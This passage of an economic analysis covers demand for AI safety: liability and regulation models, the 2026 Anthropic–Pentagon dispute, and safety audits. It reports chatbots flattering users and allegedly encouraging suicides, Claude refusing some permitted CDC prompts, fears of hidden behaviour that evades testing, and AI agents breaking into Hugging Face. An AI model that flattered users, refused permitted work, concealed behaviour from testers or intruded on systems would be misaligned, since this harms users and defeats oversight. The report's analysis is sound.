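Tsoy's analysis of a single AI provider and the competing businesses that use its model shows what happens when the businesses do bear the cost of accidents. Events take place in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to train its model on.
2. It bargains with each business separately over the fee for access.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
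4. The businesses compete by choosing how much to produce.

Each party anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy works backwards from the last one. Accidents cost a business money through fines and damage to its reputation. The avoidable part of this cost is the b/nᵝ from the earlier formula for unit cost, so it falls as the amount of safety data, n, grows. If the provider has not already supplied more, the business adds data until another data point would cost as much as it saves, which happens at

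n = (β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the price of a data point, and A is the profit the business loses for each dollar added to its unit cost.

Higher stakes increase b, so the business spends more on safety. If β is 1 and each accident becomes twice as costly, the business uses 41% more safety data. Avoidable accidents become 29% rarer, but each one costs twice as much, so the expected loss from them still rises by 41%.

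Competition enters through A. A business that cuts its unit cost earns more on each sale and also takes sales from its rivals. It counts both as gains, but the second comes at the expense of other businesses in the industry. By Tsoy's formulas, A is larger than the value that would maximise the industry's joint profit by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

where m is the number of businesses and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five businesses and a γ of 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If β is 1, each business then uses 53% more safety data than would be best for their joint profit.

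From society's point of view, the businesses may spend too little or too much on safety, depending on how alike their products are. If the benefit to consumers of cheaper and more plentiful products also counts, the same five businesses use about 3% too little safety data. When their products are more alike, with a γ of 0.8, they use about 9% too much. Neither this benchmark nor the industry's own includes harm to consumers or bystanders that the businesses do not pay for. Extra competitors can also reduce safety, because each one leaves less profit for the others. Every business then uses less safety data, even as the gap between that amount and the best amount for the industry grows.

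The provider's safety data helps every business at once, unlike data that a business collects, which helps only that business. But the provider pays the whole cost of collecting it before bargaining over fees begins and then gets only a share of the gain, so it may stop collecting too early. The businesses would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more, but each bargains with it separately.

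As long as the businesses add some safety training of their own, they make up for the provider's shortfall, and their products are no less safe. Safety costs more, though, because each business pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the provider serves enough businesses, it may do all the safety training itself, and a shortfall can then make the products less safe. The provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because usage charges raise the businesses' unit costs and discourage them from using the model.

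Tsoy also considers a provider that must pay for some of the accidents. If the law moves part of an existing cost from the businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and investment in safety does not change. By the same logic, an indemnity would change who pays for an accident but not how often accidents happen. This depends on the businesses and the provider negotiating fees, and a small business that has to accept a provider's standard terms may be unable to pay a higher fee for better protection.

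Liability for harms that nobody paid for before has a larger effect. It increases investment in safety if training can prevent most of the harm. If training can prevent little of it, liability mainly reduces profits, which leads to less investment.

The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, and its assumptions would not fit them. It treats the cost of accidents as proportional to how much people use the model, and assumes this cost falls smoothly as safety data accumulates. That is plausible for bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, which happens often enough to measure. Nobody could estimate how the cost would fall for a disaster that has never happened. The analysis also assumes that the avoidable cost of accidents is small compared with the businesses' profit margins, whereas a catastrophe could bankrupt them all. The finding that competition encourages safety therefore applies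 to routine errors.

### When a safety requirement makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a similar supply chain in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and found that a legal minimum for safety can make the final product less safe. In the model, the developer of a general-purpose AI system first invests in its safety and performance. A specialist then adapts the system for a field such as healthcare, and the two share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance.

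In Laufer and colleagues' basic example, the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the finished product has 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to have at least 0.4, a minimum it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever happens. By the researchers' formulas, the developer earns more by contributing no safety, since it saves the whole cost of its contribution and loses only a little revenue. The specialist does just enough to comply, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

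Rules for both companies can work much better. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Each company wanted the other to invest more, but without a rule neither could rely on the other to do so.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring. In that analysis, a minimum below what the businesses already achieve has no effect, and a stricter one never reduces the provider's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simplified cost function and not directly modelling competition and bargaining. Bargaining alone probably doesn't explain it, because Laufer and colleagues also tested cases in which the two companies negotiated their revenue shares after learning about the rule, and weak rules still backfired under all three bargaining methods.

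The results more likely differ because of how the downstream company reacts when the upstream company does less. In Tsoy's model, businesses aim for a fixed total amount of safety data and fill any gap the provider leaves, even without regulation, so a weak rule gives the provider nothing new to exploit. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does, unless the law forces it to add more. Which result is more realistic depends on whether companies that build on AI models do more safety work when the underlying model gets worse.

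Demanding customers could cause the same problem as weak regulation. If hospitals require a minimum level of safety from medical software but ask nothing of the company that developed the underlying model, the developer may leave more of the safety work to the software company. The hospitals' high stakes would then change who does the work without making the product safer, and might make it less safe.

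### When customers like the risk or do not share it

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which critics had accused of flattering its users, with GPT-5. Many users demanded GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Flattery can harm users directly, for instance by encouraging a reckless plan or a false belief. These customers asked for the riskier product even though they bore at least part of the risk themselves.

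The qualities customers liked in the model may have been hard to separate from those that made it risky. Wheeler and colleagues cite research finding that training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more prone to flattery, particularly with vulnerable users. Users enjoy the warmth immediately, while any harm comes later and may be hard to trace to the model. Flattery also makes the danger harder to notice, because users who are told their judgement is excellent have less reason to question it. The harm can be severe. Hindustan Times reports accusations that AI chatbots have encouraged suicides and murders.

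The protest does not prove that these users ignored the risk. Some may have understood it and decided the companionship was worth it, and others may have wanted the old model back because they had built their work around it. Protests show how strongly some people feel, but not how many customers agree with them. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people were on average least willing to delegate tasks involving mental health, but in 10% of responses they wanted an AI agent to do the entire task. A company can earn money from a devoted minority even if most people would never use its product that way.

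The victims of tools that create fake images and video are often not customers of the toolmaker. Arup, a British engineering firm, lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. The fraudsters who used the tool wanted its realism, and Arup had no subscription it could cancel in response. If a cyber policy covers this kind of fraud, the loss moves to the victim's insurer, which is not a customer either. The same is true of the victims of fake intimate images, and insurance could do little to make up for their loss.

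Honest users of such a tool have little to lose from its misuse, so demand may not fall when the risk rises, even if the victims suffer greatly. Lawsuits like Wolf River's could give the company a reason to act that does not depend on its customers. Section 230, a 1996 US law, largely shielded websites and social media companies from liability for what their users posted. The law may protect AI companies less because their products help create the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited by Hindustan Times.

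## Military buyers and the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, banned Anthropic's Claude from its systems after the company refused to lift two use restrictions that it defended partly on safety grounds. Yet the demand model suggests that armed forces should be very sensitive to safety risk, because they use AI for some of the most dangerous work there is and can test a product more thoroughly than most customers.

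### Two opposed arguments about military demand

People who expect armed forces to be highly sensitive to safety risk can argue as follows:

1. A model that fails in military use can kill the force's own troops or civilians, or escalate a conflict.
2. The armed force bears much of this loss itself and cares about much of the rest.
3. It can discover how risky a model is before relying on it.
4. It can turn to a safer model or do without one.

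If all four premises are true, demand should fall steeply when risk rises. The opposite argument starts from the enemy:

1. Adversaries are adopting AI too, and a force that falls behind them will lose battles and lives.
2. Making a model safer takes time or reduces what it can do.
3. Much of the harm from a failure falls on others, such as foreign civilians.
4. An armed force gives harm to others less weight than its own losses.

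A force that accepts these premises will take a riskier model if it can have it sooner.

Whether a military buyer waits for more testing depends on how many lives would be lost during the delay and whose lives the buyer counts. Suppose a force could use a new targeting aid now or test it for another six months. Without the aid, 30 more of its soldiers would die in those six months, but testing would prevent errors that would otherwise kill 15 soldiers and 40 civilians. A commander who counts only soldiers' lives would use the aid now, while one who gives a civilian's life more than three eighths of the weight of a soldier's would wait.

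In peacetime, no one dies this month because the military lacks the targeting aid, so the figure of 30 lives is a guess about a future war. Officials who believe war is near will guess high. The second argument also applies poorly to the worst failures, because an accidental war would hurt the force that used the model as well as everyone else.

Fear of an adversary should weaken armed forces' demand for safety only where a safer choice would take longer or leave them with less capable AI. They will respond little to a risk that every model shares, because they could avoid it only by doing without AI. But fear of an adversary gives them no reason to choose the riskier of two equally capable models that are available at the same time.

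### Reliability, obedience and freedom from restrictions

A military buyer may want a model that makes few errors even when an enemy is trying to deceive it, a model that carries out lawful orders without refusing, or a contract that allows any lawful use. A model can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. For example, it could follow every order and still mistake a school bus for a missile launcher, or it could be very reliable but come with a contract that forbids its use in certain weapons.

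The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic before 2026 suggest a strong demand for reliability and security. According to the Northern District of California's judgment in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared for top secret work. Whenever Anthropic offers a new Claude model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of humans. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The Pentagon therefore knows much more about what it is buying than an ordinary customer does, although such tests can miss rare failures.

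A model's obedience matters more to soldiers than to most users. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A refusal like this may delay a scientist by an afternoon, but for a soldier who needs an answer in seconds, it could be as dangerous as a wrong answer. A safeguard against misuse can therefore protect outsiders while making military buyers think the model is more likely to fail.

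A buyer can pay heavily for reliability and still regard a contractual use restriction as a defect, because the restriction rules out some uses without lowering the model's error rate. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on the Pentagon and could not see how the military used Claude.

### US policy before and after January 2026

In 2020, the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means that people can switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. The department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires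 realistic testing and, for certain weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before use. Under these rules, the military itself decided how much reliability and human control it needed.

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, puts speed first. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three coordinated memos the department issued that day. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He estimated neither risk, so his conclusion rests on the premise that the United States is in a race it could lose.

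Hegseth also called on the department to eliminate "blockers" to activities including data sharing, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. His list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as an obstacle, though he may have meant only to remove whatever slows testing down. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09, but the board could waive its requirements because the directive is department policy.

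The memo gives officials strong reasons to hurry. Hegseth told the department's AI office to measure how quickly its main projects put AI into use, and to rank other AI projects by speed and impact. He also wanted the military to have suppliers' newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". The unclassified memo requires no specific measure of how often models make errors. If an official delays a model to investigate a possible fault, the delay will show up in the next monthly report, but the soldiers who would benefit from it may never know about it.

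Hegseth wrote in a memo that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. A vendor's usage restrictions thus became a reason not to buy its model, however well the model performed. The memo does not abolish testing, and it shows what Hegseth wanted, not what each unit did. The dispute with Anthropic showed the memo's effect on purchases.

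### How the dispute developed

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed the military to use it in many ways that it forbids to ordinary customers, including for offensive cyber operations. But its terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick out a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the strike. In July 2025, with these terms in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

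That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's platform for general AI use. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for objecting to autonomous warfare and surveillance in his emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The first objection was mainly about reliability, which a military buyer should care about out of self-interest, while the second was mainly about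 an externality, since the people under surveillance are not the buyer.

The talks became harder after an overseas operation in January. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to press articles Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's part in it while talking to another software supplier. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

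On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods the country needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential to the military. Hegseth also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

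Amodei refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

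Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said it ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes, and its limit on autonomous weapons covered only cases where law or department policy required human control. The department could therefore loosen that limit by changing its own policy. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater", though he was writing about a direct rival. Some consumers boycotted ChatGPT over the agreement.

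### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The designations had similar effects, but the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
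| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Injunction against the government, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September |

The March injunction blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under Section 3252. Judge Rita Lin made clear that it neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

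On 8 April, the appeals court left the other designation in force while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. They had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful.

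In her August judgment, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years while praising Claude and granting security clearances. The officials' concerns about trust appeared in the record only after the disagreement became public. She also found that the government had not given Anthropic a fair chance to respond before acting, and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

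The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about motive in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it favoured more regulation of AI. He relied on Claude's trained restrictions, past refusals of government requests, and uncertainty over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in the overseas operation.

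The law before the appeals court covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's function. Katsas held that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task, and that its motives, which he called noble, make no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

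On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). On 20 November, the petition was still pending and the designation upheld by the appeals court remained in force.

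### Should a vendor be able to refuse?

The Pentagon's first argument is that voters can remove a government that uses AI badly, but not the chief executive of an AI company. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, unelected executives would together control a large part of military policy. Amodei himself accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

This argument justifies buying from another vendor, but it does much less to justify banning unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors. A vendor that refuses a particular sale does not stop the government from acting if another vendor can supply what it needs. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, but found that the broader punishment had no legal basis.

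The Pentagon can also argue that a supplier that can refuse is a supply risk, whatever its reasons for refusing. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond a restriction. A commander under missile attack could not wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. But if the company offered to grant exceptions, someone there would still have to decide when to grant them.

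The size of the risk depends on what the vendor can do after it delivers the model. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not contradict this and abandoned the claim. The government still argued that Anthropic could secretly build its moral views into a future model. Testing might not reveal such behaviour if it appeared only in rare circumstances. But this worry applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lawfare's early analysis accepted that Claude raised concerns about the vendor's reliability but found serious legal problems with the designation.

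The best argument for Anthropic's position is that current models may be too unreliable for the uses it excluded. Suppose a model selects 1,000 targets and 99% of them are correct. Without human review, it will strike about ten wrong targets. If a person checks each target and catches nine errors in ten, it will strike about one. Human review helps less if reviewers trust the model too much, but a fully autonomous weapon has no such check.

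Anthropic should also know more about Claude's weaknesses than its customers do. A company's warning that its product is not ready is more credible when the company turns down a large contract for that reason. But the warning doesn't prove that Claude was too unreliable, because Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would betray its founding purpose, which gave it moral reasons to refuse even if Claude was reliable enough. Lin's judgment cites Anthropic's own account of its training and testing, but gives no error rates for autonomous targeting that others could check.

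The two sides disagreed even about what Anthropic forbids. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC in November that the company's terms ban battlefield management and weapons development. RedState, which presents the appeals ruling as a significant win for the government, reports that Anthropic had allowed the use of Claude for weapons development and had forbidden only autonomous killing and mass domestic surveillance.

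### When a powerful buyer has other suppliers

In his remark about other vendors, Hegseth described a market with close substitutes. OpenAI was ready to sign within hours. In January, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) had already mentioned plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified military networks. Anthropic's restrictions put it at a disadvantage, and in such a market a seller can lose the whole contract over even a modest disadvantage.

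In the logit model, buyers leave one by one, but here a single order from Trump covered the whole federal government. Agencies began to cut off Claude that day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within a week. They were obeying the president, so their departure is not evidence of what they thought of Claude's safety.

A powerful buyer can also influence purchases by others. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared that the ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. A vendor that considers refusing such a buyer must therefore weigh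 the possible loss of sales to other customers as well as the contract itself.

In court, the government interpreted its orders much more narrowly. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government gave assurances that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But uncertainty can drive away even customers who are allowed to stay. After the September ruling, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins its appeal.

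The Pentagon seems to have still valued Claude. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model particularly good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use it. Mythos had fewer close substitutes than an ordinary chatbot. A company may be able to keep its restrictions if it sells something buyers cannot get elsewhere, but competitors may catch up in a fast-moving market.

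Losing the Pentagon's business also did not seriously harm Anthropic. In November, it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the largest sum ever raised in one. Investors evidently thought its other customers mattered more. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have had much less freedom to refuse.

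How much we can learn from the dispute about military demand for safety depends partly on which court was right about the Pentagon's motive. If Lin was right, the Pentagon was punishing a critic, and a quieter company might have kept both its restrictions and its contract. If Katsas was right, Anthropic lost its customer because of the restrictions themselves. OpenAI's agreement fits either view. The Pentagon may have accepted similar limits from a company it liked better, or it may have accepted OpenAI's limits because they left the final decision to the government.

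Both explanations are consistent with the Pentagon wanting a reliable model. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call it unsafe. But he treated Anthropic's warning about reliability as a demand for veto power. If other armed forces respond the same way, developers will have a commercial reason to keep such warnings to themselves. The appeals court's broad reading of "manipulate" adds to the pressure on developers, because it could cover every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests.

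### A comparison with the United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence set limits on its own use of AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which calls weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) sets more detailed rules for managing risk in military AI projects, from design and testing to use. Britain and the United States both ask for human judgement over force, but Britain has gone further than the US Directive 3000.09 by rejecting fully autonomous weapons.

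These are statements of policy, so they are weaker evidence of British demand than purchases. The phrase "context-appropriate" could also permit weapons that act with little supervision. But the British policy shows that a military buyer can want a restriction on use when it writes that restriction itself. Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons would barely limit the British armed forces, because they say they do not want such weapons. They might still object if Anthropic claimed the right to decide how much human involvement was enough.

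## Whether buyers can see the results of safety audits

The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before relying on it, but most customers lack the expertise and time to do the same, so they depend on what developers and outside auditors tell them. In the demand model, if audit visibility (k) is zero, making an AI model safer attracts no additional customers.

### Why hidden safety earns nothing

George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Sellers know whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad car) but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars still on sale, and buyers lower their offers again.

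Suppose buyers would pay $100 a month for an AI model they knew to be safe and $60 for one they knew to be unsafe. The safe model costs $85 a month to provide and the unsafe one $50. If half the models on sale are safe and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $80, the average value of a model to them. A company selling the safe model then loses at least $5 a month on every customer, so it must leave the market or stop being careful. Once only unsafe models remain, the price falls to $60. Buyers and the careful company would both have been better off with a safe model at $90.

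Cheaper safety work would not remove the incentive to skip it. If the safe model cost the careful company only $70 per customer, the company would make $10 on each one, but it could make $30 by dropping the safety work, because buyers would not notice.

A careful company could try to prove that its model is safe. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, cites papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Both argued that if companies can prove their quality at no cost, voluntary disclosure will reveal as much as compulsory disclosure would, because buyers will take a company's silence as a sign of low quality.

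In a hypothetical market, four companies sell models with a 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% chance of a serious failure each year. If none of them publishes an audit, buyers assume the average, 2.5%. The safest company gains by publishing its 1%. The average among the silent companies is now 3%, so the company with a 2% risk gains by publishing too. The average then rises to 3.5%, so the 3% company has a reason to publish. Buyers can then work out that the only silent company has the most dangerous model.

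This chain can stop partway if publication is expensive. Suppose each percentage point of perceived risk costs a company $10 million a year in sales, and auditing a model and publishing the result costs $8 million. The two safest companies still publish. But publishing would lower the perceived risk of the company with a 3% risk by only half a point, worth $5 million, so neither it nor the riskiest company publishes.

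Published results also don't help buyers identify the safer model if buyers cannot compare them. One developer might publish how often its model gives dangerous medical advice, while another publishes how often hackers can take control of its agent. Buyers cannot use these results to rank the two models, and each developer can choose the test on which its own model does best. Some developers may also publish nothing because they never tested their models, and buyers cannot tell them from developers that are hiding bad results.

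### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

A change to restaurant inspections in Los Angeles County came close to testing both arguments. Inspectors had scored restaurants' hygiene for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station filmed dirty kitchens with hidden cameras. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card, which the county ordered it to display in its window.

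Jin and Leslie used tax records to see how customers responded to the cards. The county already inspected restaurants before the cards, but a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene improved or worsened, as Akerlof's argument implies. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Revenue rose by about 0.7% at restaurants with a B and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

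An article in Choices reports that only 25% of the county's restaurants had the equivalent of an A before the grade cards were introduced. The amount of repeat business in an area did affect hygiene, but the threat of losing regular customers had not been enough to keep most kitchens clean.

For part of 1998, some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display their cards. Customers there should have treated a missing card as a bad sign, but restaurants with a B or C did about as well as those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that people had heard the cards were compulsory and assumed that a restaurant without one was still waiting for its inspection. Buyers of AI could make the same mistake, because developers release new models every few months and buyers may assume that a missing audit is just late.

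The benefit to public health is much less certain than the change in revenue. Jin and Leslie reported that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, but *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this result disappears with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced grading, so illness was likely to fall anyway. Other southern counties showed the same apparent improvement without changing how they graded restaurants.

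The cards also changed how inspectors graded. After inspectors began issuing cards in 1998, a large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was just short of an A. These inspectors worked for the county and did not depend on the restaurants for business. An evaluator who depends on an AI company for business may feel much more pressure to round up.

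A single grade works well for restaurants because nearly every diner wants to avoid food poisoning. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that a report card might work less well for health insurers, because some customers want the lowest price and others the best care. He also feared that insurers would try to improve their grades even where the criteria were poor. A single grade for AI models has the same problem. A hospital and a novelist need protection from different failures, so a model with a good overall grade may be wrong for one of them.

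### Five steps between an audit and a purchase

For an audit to affect a purchase, someone must carry it out, someone must publish the result, and buyers must be able to compare it with the results for other models, understand it and trust it. A failure at any step can make the others useless, and moderate losses at each step compound quickly. If four fifths of the information survived each of the five steps, about a third of it would reach the buyer's decision.

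Developers do much of the safety testing themselves and describe it in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, also test some models, often with access that the developer grants. They can also examine accidents, as METR did after AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Developers and outside evaluators often publish only part of their safety audit results. Developers choose what to include in a system card beyond what the law requires, and an outside evaluator may have to keep some findings confidential in return for access. System cards are also hard to compare because developers use different tests and run them under different conditions.

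Two indexes make it easier to compare AI developers. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to give the leading AI companies letter grades. The grades are easy to understand, but they apply to companies, so they don't help a customer choose between two models from the same developer. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. A developer with a dangerous model could still score well if it described the dangers in detail.

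Certificates are simple because a company either has one or does not, but buyers can easily misunderstand what they certify. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that the company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but the company could still sell a model that often fails. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, so it is closer to the product the customer uses. A buyer who sees either logo on a supplier's website may assume the product is safe. If every serious supplier has the certificate, it no longer helps buyers choose between them.

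None of these instruments gives the buyer the chance that a particular model will fail in a particular use, which is x in the demand model. A procurement department with in-house experts can roughly estimate x from a system card and some of its own tests. A small business or an individual will probably rely on a grade, a logo or the AI company's reputation.

### What people bid for a privacy label

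Some experiments have tested whether buyers would use better information if they had it. In the experiment with a mixed pool of good and bad AI systems, partial disclosure steered people away from the bad ones. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) asked people to pay for the information, but their label covered only privacy, which is one part of safety.

In one experiment, 610 people chose between a standard basket of products, worth 20 coins, and a basket personalised by AI, worth 35. Fifty coins were worth $1. To get the personalised basket, participants had to share data about themselves, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In a neutral version of the experiment, participants faced the same possible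 loss, but from a random surcharge unrelated to privacy.

When people knew the chance was 30%, about half chose the AI, whether or not their privacy was at stake. When they knew only the range, 56% chose it in the neutral version, 42% when their answers about preferences might leak, and 34% when their age, gender and income range might leak. The midpoint of the range was also 30%, so the vagueness itself seems to have put people off when their privacy was at stake. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the vagueness led people to expect the worst. If so, developers with a moderate risk may gain customers by publishing an exact figure.

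Participants then bid from 0 to 30 coins for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this method, participants do best by bidding what the label is worth to them.

People who had used the AI in the first round bid an average of 17.7 coins for the label, and those who had refused it bid 13.6. In theory, nobody should have bid more than 15, the difference in value between the two baskets. Non-users should have bid exactly 15, and users should have bid less. The label was worth 9 coins to a user who cared only about money and knew that the chance of a leak was 30%. A user who paid 17 coins for it would end up with 18, two fewer than the standard basket offered without any risk.

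Erlei and colleagues conclude that people are willing to pay for transparency and overpay for certainty. But 15 was also the midpoint of the permitted range, so people who bid at random or chose a number near the middle would have come close to the theoretical optimum too. Before anyone learned whether their data had leaked, bids were also about the same as in the neutral version, so people were apparently paying to avoid an uncertain charge, with little or nothing extra for privacy. After learning of a leak, people raised their bids by about three coins, while those who had lost the neutral lottery barely changed theirs.

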